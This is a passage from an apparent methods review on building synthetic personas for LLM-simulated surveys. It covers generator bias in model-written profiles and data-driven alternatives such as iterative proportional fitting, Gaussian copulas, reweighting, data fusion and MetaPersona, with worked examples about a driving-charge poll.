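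Amidei and colleagues then altered the questionnaires so that all 826 had the maximum score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary profiles rose from 29 to 89 percent with GPT-4o and from 3 to 97 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no evidence linking this trait to LGBTQ+ identity and worry that the models are treating a minority as disordered. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of men rose instead, from 78 to 94 percent, and the share of conservatives fell from 43 percent to zero.

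When a study designer asks a model to change one attribute in a set of profiles, the model can also change several others. A company that requests profiles of aggressive customers to test its support agent may get customers who also differ from the rest in gender, politics and religion.

A check of the supplied attributes would not have caught any of this, because the models' preferences appeared in the other details of the profiles. When the models answered the questionnaire again as the people they had described, the scores were mostly close to the originals. For example, GPT-4o's profiles averaged 3.06 out of 6 for neuroticism, compared with 3.08 in the input.

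### Profiles built around race

A supplied attribute can also distort a profile, because the generator may build the whole person around it. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this in profiles of different racial groups in *A Tale of Two Identities*. They asked 126 Americans six open questions about themselves, such as what an average day looks like and which values guide their decisions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of people with matching demographics. Each model answered at four levels of detail, from race alone to race, age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 synthetic profiles (126 people × 3 models × 4 levels of detail).

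The real people wrote mostly about work, family and how they spend their time, whatever their race. The models' Hispanic profiles stood out for words like "heritage", "vibrant" and "abuela" (grandmother), and their Black profiles for "resilience" and "Atlanta". White profiles had fewer such markers, among them "hiking" and "Midwest". The tone was again too positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models' Hispanic profiles averaged 0.81 for sentiment, compared with 0.48 for what Hispanic participants wrote.

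The profiles were also too similar to one another, more so in some groups than in others. The researchers measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between two texts from the same group. The figures below for synthetic texts come from the prompts that specified only race.

| Diversity within the group | Real people | Synthetic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.917 | 1.684 |
| Black | 1.878 | 1.388 |
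| Hispanic | 1.974 | 1.190 |
| Asian | 1.857 | 1.110 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.905 | 1.101 |

The small samples, 21 to 28 people in each of these groups, are a reason for caution. Some of the difference in tone may also come from style, since models tend to write polished prose and paid survey participants often don't. But a general difference in style would affect all groups about equally, so it does not explain why the synthetic white profiles lost so much less variety than the synthetic Asian ones.

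Giving the models more demographic detail reduced the problem but did not remove it. A second measure compares the variety within each racial group with the variety in the whole collection, and a higher score means the groups differ more from each other. The models scored 0.453 when given only race and 0.314 when given the full set of demographics, still about three times the human score of 0.105. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared texts rather than survey answers, so the effect on a simulated poll is unknown. It would presumably be largest for questions about discrimination, tradition or family, where the words "heritage" and "resilience" in a profile suggest an answer.

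### Newer generators are not reliably better

Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, asked 12 models to "brainstorm" diverse user profiles, 20 at a time, until they had 10,000 from each. They then measured how closely a profile's name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were tied to its social class, education, occupation and main interest. A score of 0 means no connection, and a score above 1 means a very strong one. Averaged over the 16 pairs of attributes, GPT-4o had the lowest score, 0.678, while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.950. For ethnicity and occupation, GPT-4o scored 0.796 and GPT-5 scored 1.368.

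These scores measure only how much P_generator(z | d) varies with d. An accurate simulation needs P_generator(z | d) to equal the population's figure, which this study does not test. Ethnicity and occupation are connected in real societies, so a generator with a score of 0 would also be inaccurate.

The results are more useful as evidence that a generator's tendencies change between versions. The earlier GPT models gave jobs in IT and software to an average of 9.5 percent of the gay people they profiled, compared with 22.3 percent for the GPT-5 series. A company that generates new profiles after each model upgrade may therefore get different answers from its simulated customers when only the generator has changed.

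### Is it the generator or the simulator?

The worked example assumed a perfect simulator. Real simulators have their own biases, which can hide those of a generator. Suppose a second simulator understates support for the driving charge among worried residents, putting it at 50 percent instead of 90.

| Estimated support for the charge | 30% of profiles worry (correct) | 60% of profiles worry (generator's share) |
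|---|---|---|
| Accurate simulator (90% and 10%) | 34% | 58% |
| Understating simulator (50% and 10%) | 22% | 34% |

The bottom right cell matches the true figure only because the errors in the profiles and the simulator cancel out. Agreement with one real poll is therefore weak evidence that a set of profiles is sound. The same profiles could be 24 points off with a better simulator, or on a question where the two errors add up.

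The most direct way to find generator bias is to compare the share of profiles that have an attribute with the share in a good survey, without running the simulator. This works well for religion or political party. It is harder for the free text of a biography, because few surveys cover details such as whether a clerk is proud of a neighbourhood garden.

Li and colleagues kept the simulator the same and changed only the profiles from one tier to the next, so the drift must have started with what the generator had added. The drift also appeared when one model answered as people whom another had described, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising its own writing.

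Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, kept the profiles fixed and changed the simulator. They took about 8,000 synthetic Koreans from a public NVIDIA dataset, with demographics sampled from official statistics and life stories written by a language model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model EXAONE then answered questions about digital services as these people. Gemini's errors followed age, consistent with a stereotype of young and old users, while EXAONE's errors looked more like a general tendency to say yes. Since the profiles were the same, this difference must come from the simulators.

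The source of errors that the simulators share is harder to identify. Both overestimated how many Koreans had used generative AI. One Gemini run produced an estimate of 41 percent, whereas the 2024 survey found 14 percent. The life stories date from early 2026 and may describe habits from after the survey, but the simulators may also have learned about later years from their training data. Kim and Cho conclude that their design cannot separate these explanations.

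Using real people's profiles removes the influence of the model that would otherwise write them. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) took the attributes of American participants in the World Values Survey and compared more than 70,000 simulated answers with the real ones. Adding the attributes to the prompt did not clearly improve the answers overall for either of the two models tested. In many cases it made them significantly worse, with some of the largest distortions in underrepresented groups. Uninformative attributes could explain the lack of improvement but not the worse answers, so the simulators must have drawn the wrong conclusions from correct information.

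According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), simulated respondents with ordinary profiles differ too much between parties and too little within them, as if people always agreed with their party. This kind of simulator bias can increase the error from generator bias. If the simulator in the driving charge example turned 90 and 10 percent support into 100 and 0, the estimate would be 30 percent from correct profiles, only 4 points too low, and 60 percent from the generator's profiles. The gap between the two estimates would grow from 24 points to 30, because every resident wrongly described as worried would become a certain supporter.

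When a profile leaves out an attribute, the simulator has to guess it. For example, if the profile omits whether a woman worries about air quality, the simulator will answer questions about it using its own associations with her age, job and town. Model-written text can therefore improve a simulation if the generator's guesses are more accurate than the simulator's would be.

This may be what happened in Korea. When Kim and Cho removed the life stories and kept only the demographics, the average error across groups defined by sex and age rose from 18.3 to 22.3 percentage points with Gemini and from 15.1 to 22.1 with EXAONE. Based on Li's tiers, one would expect the error to fall. But the stories included hobbies and media tastes, which bear directly on whether someone watches short videos or pays for a subscription, and the questions were about behaviour instead of politics. Even with the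 stories, the simulation did worse than giving every group the national average for each question, which would have produced an error of 11.6 points without any profiles.

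## How can attribute values be drawn from data instead of from the model?

The estimate of 58 percent support for the driving charge was wrong because the share of residents who worry about air quality came from a language model. If the transport authority takes that share from a survey instead, the model can no longer affect it. The same is true of every other attribute, so the designer's task is to find data for as much of the profile as possible. The right method depends on what data exist. Individual records are the best starting point, but published totals or even a few correlations can also be very useful.

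### Sampling whole records

The simplest method is to pick rows at random from a microdata file and use them as profiles. Apart from random variation, the profiles have the same joint distribution as the file, and researchers don't need to know which attributes are related.

Most survey files give each row a weight, so that people from groups that are less likely to take part count for more. The weights are rarely whole numbers, but a set of profiles can't include a fraction of a person. *GTA* (2026), a traffic simulation that uses a German travel survey, solves this with a procedure called Truncate, Replicate, Sample. It scales the weights so that they add up to the desired number of profiles, then copies each row as many times as the whole-number part of its weight. It fills the remaining places by random draw, using the leftover fractions as the odds, so a row with a scaled weight of 2.7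 gets two copies and a good chance of a third.

The main limitation is that a profile can contain only what the file recorded, and a census does not cover air quality. *GTA* and *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sample the demographics and then have a language model write a description around them. Each detail the model adds can bring back the drift that Li and colleagues measured across their tiers.

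Microdata also tend to cover too large an area. According to Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Copula-Based Approach to Synthetic Population Generation*, public files usually come from a whole state or country. Someone who needs profiles of one town has to adjust the data to match the town's published totals.

### Why independent draws fail

Suppose the authority has no microdata and only two published totals, which show that 500 of 1,000 residents have a degree and 500 have a high income. Drawing the two attributes separately puts 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250 people in each of the four combinations.

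| | Real population | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, high income | 350 | 250 |
| Degree, low income | 150 | 250 |
| No degree, high income | 150 | 250 |
| No degree, low income | 350 | 250 |

Both totals are correct, yet 200 of the 1,000 people are in the wrong cell, which is a total variation distance of 0.20.

Drawing attributes independently doesn't always make the overall result wrong. If a degree adds 20 points to support for the charge and a high income adds 10, and neither effect depends on the other, average support depends only on how many people have each attribute, so it comes out right. It comes out wrong when the combination matters. If 80 percent of people with both a degree and a high income support the charge, and 20 percent of everyone else, true support is 41 percent but the independent draws give 35. Results for subgroups can be wrong in either case, because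 70 percent of real graduates have a high income and only 50 percent of simulated ones do.

NVIDIA's collection of a million synthetic Koreans, the source of Kim and Cho's panel, treats sex, income, education and field of study as independent influences on a person's occupation, according to its documentation. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the profiles with official Korean statistics and found that age, sex and province matched almost exactly, but combinations involving occupation did not.

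| Share (%) | Reference data | Synthetic Koreans |
|---|---|---|
| Women among managers | 18.8 | 39.5 |
| Women among plant and machine operators | 9.7 | 29.3 |
| Education graduates in professional jobs | 83.0 | 40.2 |
| Engineering graduates in clerical jobs | 19.1 | 44.3 |

The figures for graduates come from a 2018 survey of people who had recently left university, so some of the difference may reflect age or changes in the job market. But when Bae limited the comparison to profiles of people aged 23 to 26 who had a four-year degree, the gap for education graduates grew.

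The synthetic profiles are even less accurate on military service. Between 26 and 29 percent of Korean men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any time, because service is compulsory. Among the synthetic men aged 19 to 25, the share is 1.1 percent, lower than among those aged 31 to 35. A simulated poll of young Korean men about conscription would therefore include almost no conscripts.

First names, by contrast, fit the year of birth well. NVIDIA's documentation lists court statistics on names by birth year and sex as a source, so the generator could sample name, birth year and sex jointly.

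Bae also checked the versions for six other countries, with mixed results. In the American version, the share of women among construction labourers is 46.5 percentage points too high, while all six occupational groups in the French version fell within Bae's tolerance. The datasets can't be ranked on these results because the countries use different occupational categories, but the results show that checking one country's version can't replace checking another's.

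### Iterative proportional fitting

*Iterative proportional fitting* (IPF) combines a table from microdata, called the seed, with published totals. It takes the relationships between attributes from the seed and the size of each group from the totals. Suppose the earlier table of degrees and incomes describes the whole region, and the authority needs 1,000 profiles for a town where 600 people have degrees and 500 have high incomes.

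IPF first multiplies each row by the factor that gives the right total. It multiplies the two cells for graduates by 600 ÷ 500 = 1.2 and the two for non-graduates by 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. Now 540 people have high incomes, so IPF multiplies the two high-income cells by 500 ÷ 540 and the two low-income cells by 500 ÷ 460. This slightly changes the number of graduates, so IPF repeats both steps until the changes are negligible.

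| | Seed | After matching degrees | After matching incomes | Final table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, high income | 350 | 420 | 389 | 395 |
| Degree, low income | 150 | 180 | 196 | 205 |
| No degree, high income | 150 | 120 | 111 | 105 |
| No degree, low income | 350 | 280 | 304 | 295 |
| *Total with a degree* | 500 | 600 | 585 | 600 |
| *Total with a high income* | 500 | 540 | 500 | 500 |

In the seed, the odds of a high income are 5.4 times as high for graduates as for others: (350 ÷ 150) ÷ (150 ÷ 350). They are still 5.4 times as high in the final table, because multiplying a whole row or column doesn't change this ratio. When IPF converges, the result is the table closest to the seed, as measured by relative entropy, among all tables that match the totals.

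But IPF adds no information about relationships between attributes. *GTA* suggests it for cases where only marginal distributions are available, but without a seed, IPF has to start from a table of equal cells, which gives the same result as drawing each attribute independently. A bad seed is just as much of a problem. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) starts from survey records written by a language model. If the model exaggerates the link between degrees and income, IPF will preserve the exaggeration in a population whose totals match the census.

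A seed from a small sample may also lack rare combinations. A cell that starts at zero stays there, since multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. Jeong and colleagues describe the usual remedy of replacing the zeros with a very small number. This lets the procedure run, but the cell's final size depends on an arbitrary choice.

The number of cells is a more serious limit, because it multiplies with every added attribute. In the survey-based tests in *Maximum entropy relaxation of multi-way cardinality constraints for synthetic population generation* (Pachet and Zucker, 2026), the full table would need about 9 × 10¹⁵ cells for 28 attributes and 2 × 10²⁶ for 40. The paper proposes a method that doesn't need the full table. The user lists the shares that matter, for instance that women aged 35 to 44 in the Paris region make up 4 percent of the population, and an algorithm searches for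 the distribution that has these shares and is otherwise as even as possible. The method's advantage over generalised raking, a relative of IPF, grew as the tests included more attributes and three-way combinations, but raking remained competitive on small problems. Because the distribution is otherwise as even as possible, the method adds no direct link between two attributes unless the user lists one, so omitting an important combination brings back the problem of independent draws.

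### Drawing from a Gaussian copula

A designer who knows how each attribute is distributed and how strongly the attributes are correlated can use a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. The Gaussian copula does this with normally distributed random numbers:

u ~ N(0, Σ),  z_j = F_j⁻¹(Φ(u_j))

Here Σ is the table of correlations, and u contains one random number per attribute. The function Φ turns each number into a percentile, and F_j⁻¹ looks up the value of attribute j at that percentile.

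Suppose the attributes are income and trust in local government, with a correlation of 0.5. The computer draws 1.0 for income from a standard normal distribution. For trust, it adds half of that number to 0.87 times a second random draw from the same distribution, where 0.87 is √(1 − 0.5²). If the second draw is 0, the value for trust is 0.5. In this distribution, 84 percent of values lie below 1.0 and 69 percent below 0.5, so this resident is at the 84th percentile for income and the 69th for trust. If the 84th percentile in the income tables is €52,000 and the 69th percentile for trust in the survey is 6 out of 10, those values go into the profile.

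With a Gaussian copula, 40 attributes require 40 distributions and 780 pairwise correlations, instead of a table with 2 × 10²⁶ cells. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, used this method to generate 5,000 psychological profiles from a study of fewer than 500 people.

The correlations in Σ are between the normal random numbers, not the finished attributes. Using the attributes' correlations in Σ makes the links between the generated attributes too weak. In the table of degrees and incomes, the two yes-or-no attributes have a correlation of 0.40. Entering 0.40 in the formula would give 316 people with both a degree and a high income, while getting the correct 350 requires a correlation of 0.59. A designer should therefore not copy published correlations between coarse categories into the formula. Statistical software can estimate the correlation needed from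 the table.

Attributes without a natural order, such as region or religion, have no percentiles, so their values have to come from another method. The Gaussian copula also assumes a particular form of dependence. It can represent trust that rises with income, but not trust that is high among rich and poor and low in between. Jeong and colleagues derive the copula directly from the microdata table, which retains more of the original pattern. In most of their tests, this copula preserved the relationships between attributes better than IPF, but it too works only for ordered attributes.

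### Closed answer lists, rules and rejection

When there is no usable data on how some attributes are related, designers can still rule out combinations that are clearly impossible. They limit each attribute to a closed list of values, such as the census categories for education, and write feasibility rules for how those values can combine. The generator then rejects or corrects any profile that breaks a rule.

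Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *ProfileFoundry*, built a generator of this kind to supply invented people for tests of AI systems, such as how they handle private information. It chooses a household type, then each member's age, then the attributes that depend on age. Some rules are absolute: nobody has a bachelor's degree before 21 or a doctorate before 25. Others only make a combination rarer. For example, the generator multiplies the chance of widowhood before 40 by 0.05, so young widows still appear occasionally.

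All 90,000 profiles from the five countries with full checks passed every rule, but they fit the official statistics less closely than Selvam and Ghosh had intended. For each country, they averaged the largest gaps for the attributes they compared. They set a limit of 7 percentage points for this average, but the results were between 7.4 and 8.9. Occupation and salary in ProfileFoundry don't depend on sex, so the data omit any real differences in these attributes between men and women with the same age and education. No consistency check could detect this, because a profile of a female bricklayer breaks no rule, however many such profiles there are. Selvam and Ghosh therefore offer the data for software tests and not as a model of any population.

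Rejection can also distort attributes that were correct before. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 profiles are aged 18 to 20, and a generator gives 30 percent of every age group a degree. Rejecting the 30 young graduates reduces the share of young people from 10 to 7.2 percent. Redrawing only their education keeps the ages right but reduces the share of people with a degree from 30 to 27 percent. The designer therefore has to compare the totals with the census again after applying the rules.

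Rules can also constrain a language model's output. In *A large language model framework for sample-free population synthesis*, Jones, Dawson and Mills (2026) had GPT-4o generate households in a fixed format for places without microdata. Their program rejected invalid households, such as a child living alone, and sent the model an error message. Listing the target shares in the prompt produced a poor fit, so before each batch the researchers showed the model the population generated so far next to the targets. For Newcastle upon Tyne, the model generated 97,238 residents, with distributions of age, sex and household size close to those in the census.

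The feedback covered only the attributes with targets. In real Newcastle couples, the most common age difference is one year, with the man older. The synthetic couples clustered at two years in either direction, and none were the same age. The rules about family structure could not have helped, because no model's output had violated them in an earlier comparison of nine models. A two-year age gap is plausible for any one couple, so only a comparison with the census shows that it is far too common.

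### Reweighting and selecting generated profiles

A designer can reweight a large set of generated profiles to match a survey. If 60 percent of the profiles describe someone worried about air quality, but only 30 percent of real residents are worried, each of those profiles gets a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, and each of the others gets 0.70 ÷ 0.40 = 1.75. With the support figures from the previous section, this lowers estimated support from 58 percent to the correct 34 percent.

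Weighting reduces precision, because a few heavily weighted profiles now determine much of the result. The 1,000 weighted profiles give about as much precision as 727 unweighted ones. Weighting also corrects only the attributes used to set the weights. If the generator described most of its worried residents as young and single, most of them will still be young and single after weighting. Nor can weighting add people who are missing from the profiles, and two of the five models that Amidei and colleagues tested produced no conservatives at all.

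*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to answers instead of attributes. A language model first wrote more than 160,000 short profiles, each from the posts of one blogger or social media user. The simulator then completed a personality questionnaire as each of these people, and the researchers compared its answers with those of a million humans.

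The researchers selected profiles in two stages. First, they estimated how common each profile's pattern of answers was among the humans and divided this by how common it was among the profiles. A ratio of 3 means that the pattern was three times as common among the humans, so the set had too few profiles of that kind. They kept the 70 percent of profiles with the highest ratios. Then they used optimal transport, which finds the way to match one set of answers to another with the least total adjustment, and gave profiles that needed less adjustment a higher chance of selection. The final set had 5,000 profiles.

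| Average error, lower is better | Personality questionnaire used for selection | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing set of profiles | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| Random 5,000 from the new pool | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| Selected 5,000 from the new pool | 0.186 | 0.226 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that their selected profiles had 33 percent less error than the best existing set on questionnaires not used for the selection. Most of that gain came from the pool of profiles, since a random selection from it had 29 percent less error than the existing set. The selection itself reduced the error by 29 percent on the questionnaire it used, but by only 5 percent on the others. This suggests that profiles based on what real people wrote are a better starting point than invented ones, and that matching profiles to one set of answers only slightly improves how well they match others.

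Another drawback of selecting by answers is that it adjusts the profiles to compensate for the simulator's errors. If the simulator understates anxiety, the procedure will choose too many anxious people. The results look right until someone uses the profiles with a different simulator, so a designer who plans to change models should reweight by attributes instead.

### Attributes that no dataset measures together

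All these methods need some information about how attributes are related, and often nobody has collected it. A transport survey may record who owns a car, and a health survey may record who worries about air quality, but if they interviewed different people, neither can show how many car owners worry about air quality. Statisticians call combining such files *statistical matching* or *data fusion*. *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information* (2020) describes a similar case in official statistics, where one European survey records income and another records spending.

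When the attributes a profile needs are split between two surveys of different people, researchers usually match respondents on attributes that both surveys contain, such as age and place of residence. They then assume that, among people who share these, the attributes found only in one survey are unrelated to those found only in the other. *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) points out that this assumption can't be tested with the two surveys alone, however large they are.

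They can, however, limit how wrong it might be. Suppose half of the region's residents own a car and 30 percent worry about air quality. The share who do both could be anything from 0 to 30 percent. Place of residence narrows the range:

| | Own a car | Worry | Both, lowest possible | Both, if unrelated | Both, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City (half of residents) | 20% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
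| Suburbs (half of residents) | 80% | 10% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Whole region | 50% | 30% | 0% | 9% | 15% |

Suppose that 90 percent of worried residents without a car support the driving charge, compared with 40 percent of worried car owners and 10 percent of everyone else. Support in the region is then between 26.5 and 34 percent, depending on how many worried residents have no car, and the usual assumption gives 29.5 percent. The authority can build one set of profiles for each extreme and report both results. *Semiparametric Inference for Partially Identifiable Data Fusion Estimands via Double Machine Learning* (2025) develops this approach for more complicated cases and accounts for the uncertainty from limited samples.

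A language model that writes both attributes into a profile also implies a figure between 0 and 15 percent, but nobody can see which. Asking a few hundred residents both questions would give a much better estimate, and *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* shows how to use such data instead of assuming the attributes are independent.

### MetaPersona: links from published research

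Psychological attributes are the most common gap in the data, since a census doesn't measure trust or anxiety. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) fill this gap in *MetaPersona* with findings from published studies. They also use these studies to decide which attributes a profile should include. Most researchers choose attributes by habit and settle for age, sex, education and perhaps political party.

Ye and colleagues started with papers from leading journals in six fields, including psychology, economics and political science. GPT-5.2 identified 11,638 studies of real people and extracted two kinds of information from their titles and abstracts: which personal attributes each study measured, and which of them it found to influence others. This cost nearly $2,000, but later users only pay for the steps that depend on their question:

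1. A search finds the 100 most relevant papers, and a language model narrows them down to 20.
2. The model merges different names for the same attribute. The program then draws a graph that leads from demographics to *latent traits*, such as media literacy, and from these to the outcome.
3. Each latent trait gets a score, equal to the number of reported links that connect it to demographics plus the number that connect it to the outcome. The three traits with the highest scores go into the profile.
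4. The program samples demographics from rows of microdata and draws each person's traits from a Gaussian copula that takes these demographics into account.

For the driving charge, the papers might contain 5 links between demographics and environmental concern and 9 between environmental concern and support for such charges, which gives environmental concern a score of 14. If trust in government scored 10, environmental concern would rank higher. The score counts how often researchers have reported a link, not how strong the link is, so a popular topic with weak effects can outrank a strong influence that only one team has studied.

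Generating a population costs between $0.16 and $0.25 because no language model writes the individual profiles. Having GPT-5.2 write life stories for the same people cost between $8.52 and $27.68, and that cost rises with each added profile.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on three surveys. One asked people to judge whether headlines were real, another asked whether the government should reduce income differences, and the third asked people to rate AI tools for programmers. The profiles used the demographics of the actual respondents. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers. The surveys use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

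| Survey and simulator | Demographics only | With a life story | With three traits guessed by a model | MetaPersona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, GPT-5.2 | 0.248 | 0.303 | 0.257 | **0.118** |
| Headlines, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.172 | 0.151 | **0.065** |
| Headlines, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.257 | **0.045** |
| Income differences, GPT-5.2 | 0.583 | 0.627 | **0.570** | 0.642 |
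| Income differences, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.416 | 0.444 | **0.360** | 0.524 |
| Income differences, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.630 | 0.371 | 0.774 | **0.364** |
| AI tools, GPT-5.2 | 0.808 | 0.863 | 0.871 | **0.616** |
| AI tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.931 | 0.900 | **0.736** | 0.763 |
| AI tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.477 | 0.773 | 0.605 | **0.466** |

MetaPersona was clearly best on headlines and usually best on AI tools. It came last on income differences with two of the three simulators, even though economists and sociologists have studied that subject extensively. Ye and colleagues suggest that the method helps most when the answer depends on traits that demographics do not capture.

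MetaPersona also predicted individual developers' views on AI tools better than the other methods did. With GPT-5.2, its agreement with the matched respondents was 0.320, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while no other method exceeded 0.073. This is surprising because the program draws traits at random for people with given demographics, so it has no other information about the particular respondent. The improvement probably comes from translating demographics into attitudes better.

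Even when a link in the profiles is correct, the model simulating the participants may not reproduce it. Among the human participants, the correlation between reflective thinking and the ability to recognise false headlines was 0.31. With MetaPersona's profiles, it was 0.29 for GPT-5.2, but 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and −0.02 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The method depends less on published data than the number of studies suggests. Abstracts rarely report how a trait is distributed, so GPT-5.2 chose a general shape for each trait, such as a bell curve or a right-skewed distribution. Most abstracts mention only the direction of an effect, so the model supplied the strength of those effects. Human reviewers who compared the output for 100 papers with the full texts judged 93 percent of the directions correct and 88 percent of the shapes at least partly plausible, but a plausible shape can still put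 far too many people at one end of a scale.

A model's preferences can therefore still enter the population, but they are easier to inspect. For the driving charge, the authority would have to check three distributions and the strengths of the links between attributes instead of reading 1,000 biographies. Where a survey has measured one of these figures, the authority can use the survey's value in place of the model's guess.

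## How can a model write out a profile without adding to it?

Once the transport authority has drawn its residents' attributes from data, it has to present them to the simulator. The simplest way is a plain list. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), a study of which demographic details to give simulated respondents, the example profile has 15 labelled lines, such as "Employment status: Full-time". The profile is followed by eight of the person's earlier survey answers and then the new question. The authority could also have a language model turn the attributes into prose, but the model might add details.

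A prose account of someone's life may bring out a more specific character than a set of labels would, because language models learned mainly from running text. It may also stop the simulator from basing its answers on one or two attributes.

In *Pay What LLM Wants*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with data from 522 Koreans in their thirties, who had answered 65 questions about their background and cultural tastes, then decided whether they would attend a concert and an art exhibition and how much they would pay. The simulators received the 65 answers either as a list or as a biographical story. GPT-4o got every decision right for 21 of the 522 people with the list and for one with the story, but this exaggerates the difference because so few simulations of either kind got everything right. On the four yes-or-no questions, the list was better by an average of 2.7 percentage points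 with GPT-4o, 1.4 with Llama 3.2 and 0.2 with Qwen 2.5. Kinzinger and Hartmann's German twins were also more accurate with a list when the profile contained the full record. The list's advantage is modest, but neither study found a benefit from prose that would justify the risk of a model adding to the profile.

### Fixed templates

A program can write the profile without a model by inserting each value into a fixed sentence. The census row from the first section then becomes "You are a married woman aged 46. You live in Seine-et-Marne, in a household of four with two cars. You have a vocational certificate and work as a clerical employee." Additions can only come from the template's wording. For example, "You drive one of your two cars" would add that she drives, when the row only gives the number of cars in her household.

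The wording of a profile can still affect the results when the facts stay the same. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) gave simulators the same demographic facts as questions with answers, as first-person sentences and as second-person sentences. It then compared the simulated Republicans' views of the two parties with those of real Republicans in a Pew survey. With Qwen2.5-72B, the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real views was 0.345 for questions and answers, 0.163 for the first person and 0.140 for the second. With Llama 3.1 70B, the second person was the worst, at 0.254, though the differences were small. A designer should therefore try several templates with the chosen simulator and report all the results.

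### Summaries of a real answer history

When a profile is based on hundreds of real answers, a summary can make it shorter and easier to use. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, tested how far the writer of such a summary should go beyond the answers. They used 100 participants from Twin-2K-500. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each person's answers and wrote three sections, on the person's background, way of making decisions, and preferences. It worked under one of three rules:

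- Use only what the person stated, and say so when there is no evidence on a point.
- Also draw conclusions from demographics or from several answers together, but label each one as an inference and give the reason.
- Infer as much as possible, and judge how reliable the person's answers about themselves are.

Two simulators, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, then answered held-out questions. They were 1.27 and 1.19 percentage points more accurate with summaries written under the third rule than with the full list of answers. But the extra inference had no detectable effect on this gain. The two looser rules improved accuracy over the strictest one by only 0.06 to 0.83 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A test with only 100 people could miss a small benefit, but these results give no good reason to let the writer speculate.

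The section on preferences, which includes budget and attitudes to risk, accounted for most of the improvement. Adding it raised accuracy on purchase decisions by 3.4 points with nano and 2.6 with mini. But it lowered accuracy by 7.4 and 11.4 points on a task about sunk costs, which tests whether people stick with something because they have already paid for it. Purchase decisions made up a third of the score. When Ye, Deng and Candogan gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight instead, the summaries' advantage over the full list remained significant only with mini. A company predicting purchases therefore has more reason to use these summaries than a researcher studying judgement in general.

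### Life stories from a base model

A *base model* has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text. Companies then train it to follow instructions and be helpful, which produces a chat model. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that this second stage replaces the many voices in the training text with a single helpful one. They found that chat models were worse than the corresponding base models at predicting what people write on Reddit, with perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) typically 50 to 100 percent higher. In their view, the cheerful profiles that Li and colleagues found are a problem with chat models, not with language models in general.

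Both papers use base models to write life stories, in four steps:

1. The researchers present open questions from the American Voices Project, starting with the story of the person's life. The base model writes the answers one at a time, continuing from the interview so far.
2. A chat model checks each answer for contradictions, computer code, comments from other speakers and similar debris. It rejects faulty answers, and the base model tries again. One rejected life story ended with credits for hurdy-gurdy sounds.
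3. The researchers put a demographic questionnaire to each finished character.
4. They match each real participant in a study with the character whose demographics are closest.

The chat model doesn't write any of the story or object to unpleasant opinions. In a test by Kang and colleagues, its checks reduced the distance from human answers by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans. Longer interviews and a larger collection of stories to match from, up to about 41,000, also helped.

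Kang and colleagues chose questions about political opponents because a simulator might answer the way outsiders imagine a Republican would, instead of the way Republicans do. In the Pew survey, real Democrats and Republicans differed by 1.63 points in how they rated Democrats. With Mistral Small, the gap was 0.05 points for the question-and-answer template and 1.02 for life stories, which was still more than a third smaller than the real gap. Life stories were usually, though not always, the best method.

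Moon and colleagues tested behaviour with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum of money with another. In a 2014 study, people gave more to supporters of their own party, by an average of 0.66 for Democrats and 0.65 for Republicans. Qwen 2.5 72B produced gaps of 0.72 and 0.73 with life stories, compared with 1.66 and 0.26 with the template. However, the prompts also stated the year of the study and reminded the simulated people of their identity. When the researchers removed both additions in a test with Mistral Small, the average gap fell from 0.72 to 0.33, so the stories alone did not produce the match.

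The writer still adds to the profile with this method, since the base model invents nearly everything. Matching ensures only that the demographics fit. The other attributes reflect the habits of people whose writing is in the training data. These people may be more varied than a chat model's characters, but they are not a representative sample of the population. Matching also works less well for small groups, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge, because there are fewer characters to choose from. The Paris authority would have to generate French stories first, and might still find no close match for a married clerk in Seine-et-Marne with two cars.

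### An attribute list taken from conversations

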